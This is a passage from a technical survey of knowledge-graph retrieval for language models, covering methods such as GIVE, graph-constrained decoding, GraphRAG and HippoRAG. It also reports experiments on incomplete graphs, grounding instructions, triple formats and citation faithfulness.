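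GIVE, which He, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *GIVE*, introduced, extrapolates by analogy. Asked whether melatonin is effective for insomnia, it works as follows:

1. It finds concepts in the graph that resemble melatonin and others that resemble insomnia, which gives two groups.
2. The language model describes how melatonin relates to the other members of its group, and does the same for insomnia.
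3. Software collects the relations that experts have recorded between members of the two groups.
4. The model judges whether each of these relations also holds for other pairs, including melatonin and insomnia, and keeps the negative judgements as well as the positive ones.
5. If no direct connection makes sense, it looks for an intermediate group, such as the compounds that a drug contains.

He and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 with GIVE outperformed GPT-4 on scientific questions, and that accuracy rose in the best case from 43.5 to 88.2 percent. The method suits fields in which similar things behave alike, as related drugs often do. It suits the dairy graph badly, because Harbour Foods' control of Lind Dairy is almost no evidence about whether it controls another dairy. The recorded facts suggest what to consider but don't entail the answer. The model decides which relations carry over,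 so the result still depends on its own knowledge of the field.

### Searching the web when the graph has a gap

A system can also search elsewhere for a missing fact instead of inferring it. In *Plan Then Retrieve*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Graph-RFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, to plan a series of sub-questions, look each one up in the graph, and search the web when the graph returns nothing. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised web searches when the graph was complete.

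| Question set | Complete graph | 40% of key triples deleted | Same, without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 80.7 | 67.2 | 62.6 |
| WebQSP | 90.6 | 86.3 | 83.4 |
| GrailQA | 84.6 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| SimpleQuestions | 76.9 | 62.4 | 57.3 |

Web search recovered 3 to 5 points, surprisingly little for questions about public facts. Even SimpleQuestions, where one triple answers each question, lost 14.5 points with web search. The reference answers may explain part of the loss. Song and colleagues attribute some errors to documents that give a different answer from the reference, or the same answer under another name. For instance, a current web page won't name Ollanta Humala, the reference answer, as president of Peru.

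### Whether stronger models close the gap

Most of these experiments used models that were old or small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might work out the missing facts. El Khatib and Difallah tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both 2026 models. In this table, "incomplete" means that they deleted 40 percent of the triples on the path to the answer, along with every other relation between the same pairs of entities. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

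| Model and question set | No graph | Think-on-Graph, complete | Think-on-Graph, incomplete | Explore-over-Graph, complete | Explore-over-Graph, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, WebQSP | 76.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3.5, CWQ | 54.1 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 64.4 | 55.7 |
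| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

The reply is partly right. On CWQ, the deletions lowered Think-on-Graph's score by 9.3 points with GPT-3.5 and only 3.9 with GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 also answers far more of these questions without a graph, 74.0 percent against 54.1. With the incomplete graph, Think-on-Graph on GPT-5.5 scored 74.1 percent on CWQ and 78.6 on WebQSP, about what the model scores from memory. The loss shrank mostly because GPT-5.5 depends less on the graph, which is not evidence that it infers more from it. Opus 4.8 on CWQ is an exception, since the incomplete graph still raised its score by more than 5 points over using no graph.

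El Khatib and Difallah write that their system's results on incomplete graphs remain "well above" those of the models alone. That description fits GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on WebQSP, where the incomplete graph improved each model's score by 4.7 points. But GPT-3.5 gained only 1.6 points on each question set, and GPT-5.5 gained only 1.9 on CWQ.

Better models don't always lose less accuracy when facts are missing. GraSP, with GPT-5.2 writing the answers, fell from 82.6 percent on the complete version of CWQ to 68.6 percent on the incomplete one. Some loss is unavoidable, because the incomplete version is made by deleting triples without guaranteeing that the missing facts can be inferred from what is left.

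BRINK keeps the premises, so running a 2026 model on it, with numbers in place of names, would be a much better test. El Khatib and Difallah ran BRINK only with GPT-3.5 and readable names. There is some reason to expect a strong model to do well, since GPT-4o could already apply a mined rule at least nine times in ten when given the rule and the premises. A newer model would have to search better, by realising that it may be able to infer a phone's series from its successor and then fetching those triples from a graph of 20 million.

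## Whether answers follow the evidence in the graph

GPT-5.5 answered about as many questions from memory as it did with an incomplete graph, so a model may give a correct answer and a path through the graph without having used that path. To find out, an experimenter has to test separately whether the path exists in the graph, whether it supports the answer, and whether the answer depends on it.

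Suppose a user asks who ultimately controls Fjord Cheese. The system answers "Nordhavn Group" and cites this path:

> Nordhavn Group → controls → Harbour Foods → controls → Lind Dairy → controls → Fjord Cheese

Software can easily check whether a path exists in the graph by looking up each of its three triples. A path that included (Olsen Creamery, controls, Fjord Cheese) would fail this check.

A path supports an answer if the answer follows from it. Here a rule engine can apply the control rule and derive that Nordhavn Group controls Fjord Cheese. Nordhavn Group "ultimately" controls it only if nobody controls Nordhavn Group, which a graph with missing facts can't establish. Most questions have no suitable rule, so a person or another model has to judge whether the path supports the answer. For example, the graph may contain a path through a city where both companies are based, but that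 path isn't evidence of control.

To test whether the answer depends on the evidence, the experimenter replaces Nordhavn Group in the first triple with an invented company, Vestland Holding, and sees whether the answer changes. The experimenter also has to check that no other path in the evidence leads to Nordhavn Group, because such a path would keep the old answer correct.

*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) contains a clear example of the dependence test, though it uses causal graphs, whose arrows show which variables influence which, instead of knowledge graphs. Qwen3.5-27B had to judge a hypothesis from a graph. When the experimenters substituted another valid graph that reversed the correct verdict, the model's answer flipped in 173 of 192 cases. In a control that changed only how the graph was written, it flipped in 2. The model had only the graph to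 go on, so the experiment shows that a model can follow a graph closely, but not that it will when it has also memorized an answer.

### Restricting generation to paths in the graph

Software can guarantee that a cited path exists by filtering the model's output as it writes. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, do this with a prefix tree, a structure in which texts that begin alike share a branch until they diverge. Luo also led the work on Reasoning on Graphs. The newer system works like this:

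1. Software starts at the entity in the question and collects every path of up to two hops.
2. It writes each path as a line of text, splits the line into tokens and stores the tokens in the prefix tree.
3. A fine-tuned model writes a marker that opens a path. From then on, software tracks the model's position in the tree and gives probability zero to every next token that doesn't continue a branch.
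4. The model picks its next token from those that remain. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the path is complete.
5. The filter switches off, and the model writes a candidate answer.
6. A beam search produces ten paths and candidate answers at once. A second, general model reads them and writes the final answer.

Let $q$ be the question, $u$ the path so far and $w$ a possible next token. $C(uw)$ is 1 if some stored path begins with $uw$, and 0 otherwise. The filtered probability, rescaled so that the remaining options add up to 1, is

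$$P'(w \mid q,u) = \frac{P(w \mid q,u)\,C(uw)}{\sum_{w'} P(w' \mid q,u)\,C(uw')}$$

Rescaling the probabilities after filtering can lead a model to follow the wrong relation. Treat each relation name as one token, and suppose that after "Fjord Cheese" the model gives "acquired by" a probability of 0.70, "based in" 0.15 and "controlled by" 0.05. If the graph has only the last two relations, the filter removes "acquired by", and rescaling raises "based in" to 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, and "controlled by" to 0.25. The model will probably write a real path about where Fjord Cheese is located, although the question was about control. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) concludes that, for a fixed line of reasoning, filtering the final answer generally improves it, but filtering the reasoning helps only if what the filter lets through meets a suitable condition.

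In Luo and colleagues' tests on WebQSP and CWQ with the filter on, every path behind a correct answer existed in the graph. With it off, accuracy and the share of real paths both fell on WebQSP. On CWQ, accuracy hardly changed, but only 48.1 percent of the correct answers came with a path that existed, so the filter mostly replaced invented paths with real ones. Asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unfiltered model wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa and then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so the answer can't have come from the path.

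A path can also exist in the graph and end at the right answer without supporting it. Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the filtered model followed a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas and then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. That path shows only that the two have a child together, so the same kind of path would lead to a wrong answer for a couple who had never married.

Under the two-hop limit, every permitted path from Fjord Cheese in the dairy graph stops at Harbour Foods or earlier, so no path can contain Nordhavn Group. *Decoding on Graphs* filters one triple at a time instead. It lifts the filter after each triple so that the model can write freely, and it expands the permitted part of the graph as the reasoning proceeds. This could let a model follow the control chain to its end.

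*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that Luo and colleagues' filter isn't applied to the candidate answers or the final answer. The paper treats a path's membership in the graph and its fit with the question as separate requirements. The filter also can't detect whether the graph is up to date, so after the 2025 sale it would still accept paths through the outdated control triple.

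### Correct, wrong and diluted evidence

A simpler way to tie answers to evidence is to instruct the model to use only that evidence. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) measures the effects of this instruction and of the evidence itself in 16 experiments on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

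The 125 questions concern entities in Wikidata. For each one, Canedo used the formal query that defines the answer to assemble 50 triples. These were the answer path, meaning the triples that lead to the answer, and true facts about nearby entities. The experiments varied the evidence in four ways:

- Correct evidence was the question's own 50 triples.
- Wrong evidence was the triples of another question.
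- Diluted evidence kept the answer path but replaced a quarter, half or all of the other triples with triples from another question.
- With no evidence, the prompt stated that no facts were available.

Under a strict instruction, the model had to answer using only the provided facts and list the triples it used. Under a permissive one, it could combine the facts with its own knowledge. Scores are F1, from 0 to 1.

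| Evidence | Strict instruction | Permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Wrong | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | not run |

When given no facts and simply asked to answer to the best of their knowledge, the models scored 0.299. The strict instruction cut that score by a factor of 8.6, so it does keep models from answering from memory.

With wrong evidence and the permissive instruction, the models fell back on memory. They scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. No model has memorised a private graph, so nearly all questions about one would be questions the models could not answer without it. GPT-5 did slightly better with wrong triples than with none (0.387 against 0.334), while Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027. The prompts in these two conditions were not identical, so small differences mean little.

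Giving a model wrong evidence only partly tests whether its answers depend on the graph, because the substituted triples are about something else and offer no competing answer. For example, a model asked about Fjord Cheese might be given facts about a football club. This doesn't show whether the model would accept Vestland Holding as the owner if the graph named it. Canedo notes that measuring the effect of a poisoned graph would require triples deliberately chosen to conflict with the right answer.

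An early comparison by Canedo gave the strict instruction only to models with a graph, and the graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on three-hop questions and by 0.338 on four-hop questions. When both sides had the strict instruction, the graph raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two and 0.268 at three. The gain at four hops was 0.147, but there were only 12 questions and the result was not significant. Canedo retracted the earlier finding. Any experiment that forbids the use of memory on only one side can produce the same kind of error.

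The strict instruction's effect on performance when the evidence is correct remains unknown. It makes models begin with "Answer:", which the scoring program reads easily, while the permissive instruction lets them reply in prose. The strict instruction appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when the scoring program had a fallback for reading prose, and to raise it by 0.039 when it did not. Both differences were statistically significant. Because the direction of the effect depends on the scoring method, the difference of 0.048 between the strict and permissive scores in the table's first row is not a reliable measure of the instruction's effect.

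### Whether compact and precise evidence helped

Diluting the evidence barely changed accuracy. F1 was 0.579 when all 50 triples came from around the question's entities, and 0.584, 0.583 and 0.583 when a quarter, half and all of the surrounding triples were replaced. The result was the same for the 48 questions that models could not answer unaided, so the models' memory does not explain the lack of effect. The share of cited triples that matched the supplied ones fell from 0.914 to 0.888.

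The number of triples made no difference either. On the 77 questions that Canedo could test at every size, F1 was 0.752 with the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50. These differences were within the margin of error. Going from 50 triples to 200 changed F1 by 0.007. Putting the answer path first instead of scattering its triples had no effect.

These results count against the claim that graphs help by sparing the model distracting text, because compact evidence saved tokens without improving answers. But the tests covered a narrow range. The answer path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so even the most diluted evidence was about half relevant. Canedo tested dilution on only four of the models and constructed the evidence without a retriever. In practice, a retriever might lose part of the answer path.

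Beyond that range, irrelevant evidence can make answers worse. When Luo and colleagues skipped the path-writing model and gave ChatGPT every path within two hops, F1 (out of 100) fell from 73.2 to 52.9 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 37.5 on CWQ. The difference from Canedo's results could be because ChatGPT is much older than Canedo's models, or because there can be a very large number of paths near a well-known entity. With a current model and a few hundred triples, a developer should worry more about missing a triple on the answer path than about including irrelevant ones.

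Two other changes to the prompt lowered F1. Telling models to list their evidence before answering lowered it by 0.021, though it raised the share of cited triples that matched the supplied ones by 0.028. Telling them to follow the connections step by step lowered F1 by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions of two to four hops.

### Seven ways of writing the same triples

A triple has no fixed written form, so a developer has to choose one for the prompt. Canedo gave all six models the same 50 triples in seven formats, across 5,250 trials that used the strict instruction.

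| Format | How it writes a triple | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Harbour Foods controls Lind Dairy." | 0.58–0.59 |
| Table | One row, with columns for subject, relation and object | 0.58–0.59 |
| Cypher, a graph query language | Numbered nodes joined by an arrow labelled CONTROLS | 0.58–0.59 |
| N-Triples | Three full web identifiers, with the names in a comment | 0.58–0.59 |
| Turtle | Short codes grouped by subject, with names in comments | 0.589 |
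| JSON-LD | Nested brackets with codes for the relations | 0.503 |
| RDF/XML | Markup tags with codes for the relations | 0.495 |

Length did not explain the ranking. Fifty triples took 644 tokens on average in prose and 2,383 in N-Triples, yet they scored about the same. Canedo suspects that the two weakest formats scored low because they give only Wikidata's codes for relations, such as P166 for "award received". That would fit the BRINK result that models do better with readable names. However, the paper's printed sample of Turtle also shows codes for relations, and Turtle scored highest. Settling the matter would require testing JSON-LD with readable relation names, which Canedo did not do.

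The format mattered mainly for one-hop questions, where the best and worst formats differed by 0.234, compared with 0.036 at three hops. This may not mean that format matters less on harder questions, because all the one-hop and two-hop questions came from one benchmark and all the longer ones from another. Format can't help a model find answers missing from the supplied triples, which contained every answer for 76 of the 82 questions from the first benchmark but for only 16 of the 43 from the second.

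Models answered equally well with Turtle, prose and a table, but with Turtle they more often cited triples that had not been supplied. In Turtle, 79.6 percent of the cited triples were among those supplied, compared with 90.2 percent in prose and 90.7 percent in the table. This is a reason to use prose or a table in a system that shows its evidence to users.

### Missing triples filled from Wikipedia

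When a system adds missing triples to a graph, a path can exist only because of those additions. A natural safeguard is to accept a new triple only if a passage supports it. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) tested whether passage support is a good sign that a triple is correct. It used CWQ and WebQSP with 20 or 40 percent of the key triples deleted, so the missing facts were known.

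They compared two systems built on Qwen2.5-7B. Generate-on-Graph accepts every triple that the model produces from memory. Their own system, TGComplete, searches Wikipedia text, extracts a candidate, and accepts it only if it doesn't conflict with the graph and scores at least 0.5 on

$$0.35\, s_{multi} + 0.65\, s_{llm}$$

Here $s_{multi}$ rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles in which the two entities appear together. The other term is the model's rating of whether the passages support the triple: 1 for yes, 0.6 for uncertain and 0 for no. A triple rated yes passes whatever the value of $s_{multi}$, and one rated no always fails. An uncertain rating contributes 0.39, so the triple can pass if the two entities appear together in enough articles.

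The test was run with 40 percent of the key triples deleted. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the passages supported the accepted triples.

| System and question set | Triples accepted | Matched a deleted triple, % | Supported by a passage, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-on-Graph, CWQ | 507 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| TGComplete, CWQ | 158 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Generate-on-Graph, WebQSP | 370 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
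| TGComplete, WebQSP | 257 | 21.4 | 11.7 |

TGComplete did better on both measures, but most of its triples still neither matched a deleted triple nor had a supporting passage. The match column probably undercounts correct triples, since a true fact that Freebase never contained counts as a miss.

Kang and colleagues then looked only at the correct triples, those that matched a deleted triple or one still in the graph. For 76 to 96 percent of them, a search of all 6,040 Wikipedia articles in the collection found no supporting passage. Requiring support therefore discards many correct facts. Of the candidates that TGComplete rejected, 24 percent on CWQ and 50 percent on WebQSP were correct.

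Kang and colleagues explain that many Freebase facts never appear in a single passage that names both entities. Some involve artificial entities, like those needed to describe a company sale, and others are spread over several sentences. Even a passage that names both entities may need interpretation. "Harbour Foods bought 60 percent of Lind Dairy" shows that Harbour Foods controls Lind Dairy only to a reader who knows that a majority of shares gives control. The search did not combine passages or look beyond this collection, so some of the unsupported facts may have support that it missed.

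The added triples seldom affected the final answer. Kang and colleagues traced the correct answers and found that 91 to 97 percent did not depend on any unsupported addition. This explains why the two systems' accuracy did not differ detectably although the quality of their added triples did. For Generate-on-Graph on CWQ, the triples left in the graph already led to the answer in 66.1 percent of cases. In another 30.5 percent, no path led to the answer even with the additions, and the model supplied it directly. These answers would have failed the existence test if the system had cited a path for them.

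### Ontologies as checkers of answers

When a model writes a formal query, the database can return only what the graph contains, so the evidence is certain to exist there. If the model reports the result unchanged, the answer also depends on the graph. But the query may answer a different question from the one asked, and Orzechowski and colleagues tested whether an ontology can be used to detect this mismatch.

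Suppose that an ontology for the dairy graph states that only companies can control or be controlled, and that no city is a company. It can catch, miss or wrongly flag a query:

- A query for the controller of Bergen breaks the rules, so the checker rightly flags it.
- A query for the number of employees at Lind Dairy is correct, but if nobody declared an "employees" relation in the ontology, the checker flags it anyway.
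- Asked who controls Lind Dairy, a model may reverse the relation and find Fjord Cheese, which Lind Dairy controls. Both are companies, so the checker passes a wrong answer.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested UniProt's own curated ontology and several generated ones. Software derived one by recording which classes and relations occur together at least five times in the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote others from the same summary of the data and a sample of entries. For a further set, the researchers disguised UniProt's names so that the model could not just recall the published ontology. They ran the checks on answers from the seven models' agents and on queries with planted faults.

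| Source of the check | Wrong answers flagged, % | Correct answers flagged, % | Planted faults caught, % | Correct queries flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 18.9 | 16.8 | 60.1 | 15.0 |
| Derived from the data | 8.2 | 3.5 | 75.6 | 9.7 |
| Written by Opus 5.5, three attempts | 6.7, 8.6, 43.4 | 3.2, 6.6, 24.3 | 54.5, 57.1, 69.6 | 1.2, 6.3, 29.4 |
| Written by Opus 5.5, names disguised | 5.0 | 1.8 | 55–56 | 1.2–1.3 |
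| No ontology, flag empty results | 2.5 | 0.1 | 79.2 | 0.0 |

The curated ontology caught more of the agents' wrong answers than most of the other ontologies, but its flags were 1.6 points more precise than random ones, a difference within the margin of error. The ontologies written from disguised names raised few false alarms but missed 95 percent of the wrong answers. Repeating the procedure with the real names produced very different checkers, one of which flagged almost a quarter of the correct answers.

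The planted faults make all the checkers look better than they are, because most of the faults produced queries that returned nothing. The derived ontology had a further advantage, since Orzechowski and colleagues used its own record of patterns to create some of the faults. The curated and derived ontologies caught none of the 245 faults that changed a query's meaning, such as replacing the smallest value with the largest. The ontologies written from disguised names also caught none.

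Most false alarms came from reading the ontology too strictly. Annotators examined 32 of the curated checker's false alarms and agreed that 17 came from a term that the ontology doesn't declare. Another 11 came from treating a missing type as a violation when a rule engine would have inferred the type, as in the Anna Lind example.

Each flag gave the agent one more try. After a flag from the curated ontology, the agents corrected 28.3 percent of the flagged wrong answers and made 1.0 percent of the flagged correct ones wrong. Overall accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 points, depending on the model. The median retry used about 66,000 tokens, so false alarms wasted computing more than they reduced accuracy.

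Orzechowski and colleagues also had a language model judge the question, query, result and answer together. Unlike an ontology, the judge could compare the query with the question, and it caught all 41 changes of meaning it was shown. Its flags were 15.8 points more precise than random ones. But when the agents acted on its objections, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

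### Faithfulness to retrieved passages

Similar problems affect systems that cite passages. A model told to cite numbered passages has little chance to invent one, so most research tests whether the passage supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that the passage must also have influenced the statement, because a model can answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to agree.

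To test for this, they copied a few words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited for those words, and asked the question again. A model that had drawn on its original source should keep citing it. Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, cited the altered passage in 57 percent of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12 percent when it was unrelated.

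Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they inserted four words from its answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

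| Question set | Citations that moved to the altered passage, % |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 |

In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage the model already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 79 to 90 percent of the new answers. In the control, without the planted words, it cited the passage every time, so the high rate came from how they had selected the passages. They also concede that a moved citation is not always unfaithful, because the altered passage now contains the words.

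They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two cited about as faithfully as the original model, and the third, R-Search, was 3 points worse on the web pages. Better answers did not come with more faithful citations, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that accuracy on CWQ was nearly the same with real and invented paths.

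None of these experiments planted decoys among triples, so there is no matching figure for graphs. The closest is that about 85 percent of the triples Canedo's models cited were among those supplied. That figure measures whether cited triples were supplied, while the planting test measures whether answers depend on the evidence, so comparing the two can't show whether models are more faithful to triples or to passages.

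## Turning a document collection into a graph

An organisation that has only documents must extract a graph from them before it can use graph retrieval. Software splits the documents into chunks, and a language model lists the entities and relations in each chunk. The software then merges different names for the same entity and links every triple to its source text. A fact can go missing or change its meaning at any of these steps.

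Suppose a collection of business news contains this report:

> Harbour Foods bought 60 percent of Lind Dairy in 2021. It also owns Olsen Creamery. Lind Dairy owns all of Fjord Cheese.

### Splitting the text

Chunk size matters because a model extracts less per page from a long text than from a short one. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh et al., 2024) introduced GraphRAG, the Microsoft system that gave graph methods their usual name. In one of its tests, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity mentions from chunks of 600 tokens as from chunks of 2,400. Shorter chunks cost more because they require more model calls, and they separate sentences that depend on each other. If a boundary falls after the first sentence of the report, the next chunk begins with "It", and the model can't identify the owner of Olsen Creamery. GraphRAG reduces this problem by overlapping neighbouring chunks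 by 100 tokens.

GraphRAG can also recheck a chunk after extraction. It asks the model whether any entities are missing and, if the answer is yes, prompts it again, stating that many were missed. Edge and colleagues report that this allows larger chunks without a drop in quality, but their evidence is a count of entity mentions, which doesn't show whether the additional ones were correct.

### Extracting entities and relations

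Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, describe a system that prompts the model twice for each passage. The first prompt asks for the named entities. The second asks for triples that each contain at least one of those entities, with names in place of pronouns. A good result for the report would be:

> (Harbour Foods, bought, Lind Dairy)
>
> (Harbour Foods, owns, Olsen Creamery)
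>
> (Lind Dairy, owns, Fjord Cheese)

The triples leave out the share and the year. A model could keep them by writing (Harbour Foods, bought, 60 percent of Lind Dairy in 2021), but the object would then be the whole phrase, which is a different entity from "Lind Dairy", and the path from Fjord Cheese to Harbour Foods would be broken. The published example from HippoRAG contains a triple of this type, (Vila Franca de Xira, had population of, 136,886 in 2011), which does no harm because nobody needs to continue a chain from a population figure.

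GraphRAG keeps such details in a short description attached to each entity and relation, but these descriptions can introduce mistakes. In the worked example by Edge and colleagues, a news item reports that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip has just gone public. The extracted description says Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded", but the news item doesn't report that the ownership ended. A parent company can list a subsidiary on a stock exchange and keep most of the shares, so the description may wrongly imply that Quantum Systems no longer controls NeoChip.

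A model can also attach a detail to the wrong fact. The passage about Vila Franca de Xira, a Portuguese town, says that French followers of Portugal's first king, Afonso Henriques, founded it around 1200. The extracted triple is (Afonso Henriques, was Portugal's first king in, 1200). In another case, GPT-3.5 left out the years of the Mexican–American War, which the passage gave in brackets and the question depended on. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues say that models routinely ignore such information about time.

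To measure these errors, they wrote down 239 triples by hand from 20 passages and compared them with GPT-3.5's output. Of the triples the model extracted, 68 percent were right (precision), and it extracted 55 percent of the right triples (recall). Recall was 49 percent on the ten longest passages and 66 percent on the ten shortest. Newer models should do considerably better. Missing triples compound over a chain just as false ones do. If recall is 55 percent and omissions are independent, a graph would contain both links of a two-hop chain only about 30 percent of the time. A fact stated in several documents is more likely to be in the graph, because the model has several chances to extract it.

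### Merging names

Suppose some reports shorten Lind Dairy to "Lind", and an unrelated shipping company is also called Lind. In the version that Edge and colleagues tested, GraphRAG merges two entities only if their names match exactly. It would therefore keep "Lind" and "Lind Dairy" apart, but merge the dairy's mentions as "Lind" with those of the shipping company. If the shipping company controls a tanker operator, a rule engine could then derive that Harbour Foods controls the tanker operator too.

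Edge and colleagues say that GraphRAG is generally resilient to duplicate entities because they tend to end up in the same summary. That is a reasonable defence for questions about broad themes, but it doesn't help with counting subsidiaries or following a chain of relationships.

HippoRAG embeds every name and links two names as synonyms, without merging them, when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. A false link does less damage than a false merger because each entity keeps its own triples. From 11,656 passages, HippoRAG extracted 107,448 triples and added up to 191,636 synonym links, depending on the embedding model. Removing these links lowered the share of needed passages found in the first five results from 89.1 to 85.6 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions centred on named entities, and from 51.9 to 50.2 percent on MuSiQue.

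A more careful method matches each mention to an entry in an external dictionary. *Dissecting GraphRAG* (Nishida, Munne and colleagues, 2026) used the medical vocabulary MeSH and the public graph DBpedia, and its models scored 86 to 91 percent on choosing the right entry. This works for diseases and famous people, but a small private dairy is probably in neither dictionary, so matching it would require compiling a list of companies first.

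### A fixed schema or free relations

A model that isn't told which relations to use copies the wording of the text. The graph that HippoRAG extracted from those 11,656 passages has 21,714 different relation names. One report might yield "bought", another "took over" and another "is the parent of", and a control rule that uses only the relation "controls" would apply to none of them.

With a fixed schema, the prompt lists the permitted relations and the model has to fit each sentence to one of them. Software can then run rules and formal queries over the resulting graph. But the model has to judge what a sentence implies. It should write (Harbour Foods, controls, Lind Dairy) after reading that Harbour Foods bought 60 percent of Lind Dairy, but not after reading only that it "bought a stake". The graph also omits facts for which the schema has no relation, such as who supplies milk to whom.

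Graphwise's *From Retrieval to Reasoning* reports a test of adding a schema to HippoRAG. Graphwise sells graph databases, so it has an interest in the result. One language-model agent built an ontology from the relations that HippoRAG extracted, another extracted a new graph that followed the ontology, and a third repaired errors. On 73 two-hop questions from MuSiQue, the extended system answered about 95 percent correctly and plain HippoRAG 86 percent. On 69 questions of two to four hops, the extended system answered 59 correctly on average and HippoRAG 51 or 52.

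The gain may not come from the schema. The extended system kept everything HippoRAG retrieved and added the results of SPARQL queries, so it had two sources of evidence where HippoRAG had one. A fairer test would have given HippoRAG a second search. The samples are also small, and the model answered 71 percent of the two-hop questions without retrieval.

### Links back to the passages

The last step records which passage each triple came from. Graphwise gives the example of the triple "John knows Jane", which links to a paragraph about their meeting at a jazz bar in Chicago. In the dairy example, the triple omits the size of Harbour Foods' stake, but a user can follow the link to the passage and find that it is 60 percent. An editor who hears of the 2025 sale can use the links to find which triples came from the old report.

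A link shows which passage a triple came from, but not whether the passage supports it. The false triple about Afonso Henriques, for example, would link to a real passage. Repetition can also mislead. GraphRAG weights each relation by how often it turns up, so if five newspapers reprinted one mistaken report, the false relation would have a weight of five.

### Searching by communities

A system can use the graph in two main ways. It can have a model summarise parts of the graph and answer from the summaries, as GraphRAG does, or it can use the graph only to find passages, as HippoRAG does.

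GraphRAG groups the entities into communities with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with many internal links and few external ones. It then divides each community into smaller ones until no further split is possible. A language model writes a summary of every community. For the smallest communities, GraphRAG adds descriptions of entities and relations to the model's prompt, most important first, until the prompt is full. A relation's importance is the combined number of links that its two entities have.

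In the graph of five control triples, Harbour Foods has four links, Lind Dairy has two and every other company has one. The relation between Harbour Foods and Lind Dairy therefore scores 4 + 2 = 6. Harbour Foods' relations with Nordhavn Group, Olsen Creamery and Skagen Butter score 5 each, and Lind Dairy's relation with Fjord Cheese scores 3. If space runs out, Fjord Cheese is the first company left out. This order works for summarizing the whole group but not for answering a question about its smallest member.

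For a question about the whole collection, GraphRAG uses global search:

1. Software chooses a level of the hierarchy, shuffles the summaries at that level and divides them into batches.
2. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100.
3. Software discards answers rated 0 and sorts the rest by rating.
4. The model combines as many of these as fit in the prompt into a final answer.

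Edge and colleagues tested global search on podcast transcripts and news articles, with 125 broad questions for each, such as how guests view the effect of privacy laws. A language model judged the answers from summaries more comprehensive than those from passage retrieval in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons. But applying the same four steps to the source text, without a graph, worked almost as well. The best level of community summaries beat that method on comprehensiveness in 57 percent of comparisons for the podcasts and 64 percent for the news. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of distinct claims per answer. Most of the improvement over passage retrieval therefore seems to come from covering the whole collection.

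The graph did greatly reduce the amount of text the model had to read for each question. The top-level summaries of the podcasts came to 26,657 tokens, compared with 1,014,611 for the transcripts. This helps a lot if a user asks many broad questions about a stable collection, but a user who adds documents every day has to keep generating new summaries.

The GraphRAG software also offers local search, a method for questions about particular entities that Edge and colleagues had only proposed. *Fusing Knowledge and Language* (Chaudhary, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes the search as expanding from the relevant entities to their neighbours and drawing on the relations, claims and community summaries around them. A local search for who controls Fjord Cheese would easily find Lind Dairy. Whether Nordhavn Group appears depends on how far the search expands and whether a summary mentions it.

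### Searching by personalised PageRank

HippoRAG spreads relevance outwards from the entities in the question using personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. The algorithm can be pictured as a walker who starts at an entity from the question and follows a random link at each step, but sometimes jumps back to the start. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes an entity's score as the long-run probability of finding the walker there.

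The ranking is "personalised" because the starting entities raise the probability of nodes close to them, as *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* explains.

Let $s$ be the starting distribution, $p^{(t)}$ the walker's probabilities after $t$ steps, and $c$ the probability of jumping back. Then

$$p^{(t+1)} = c\,s + (1-c)\,W p^{(t)}$$

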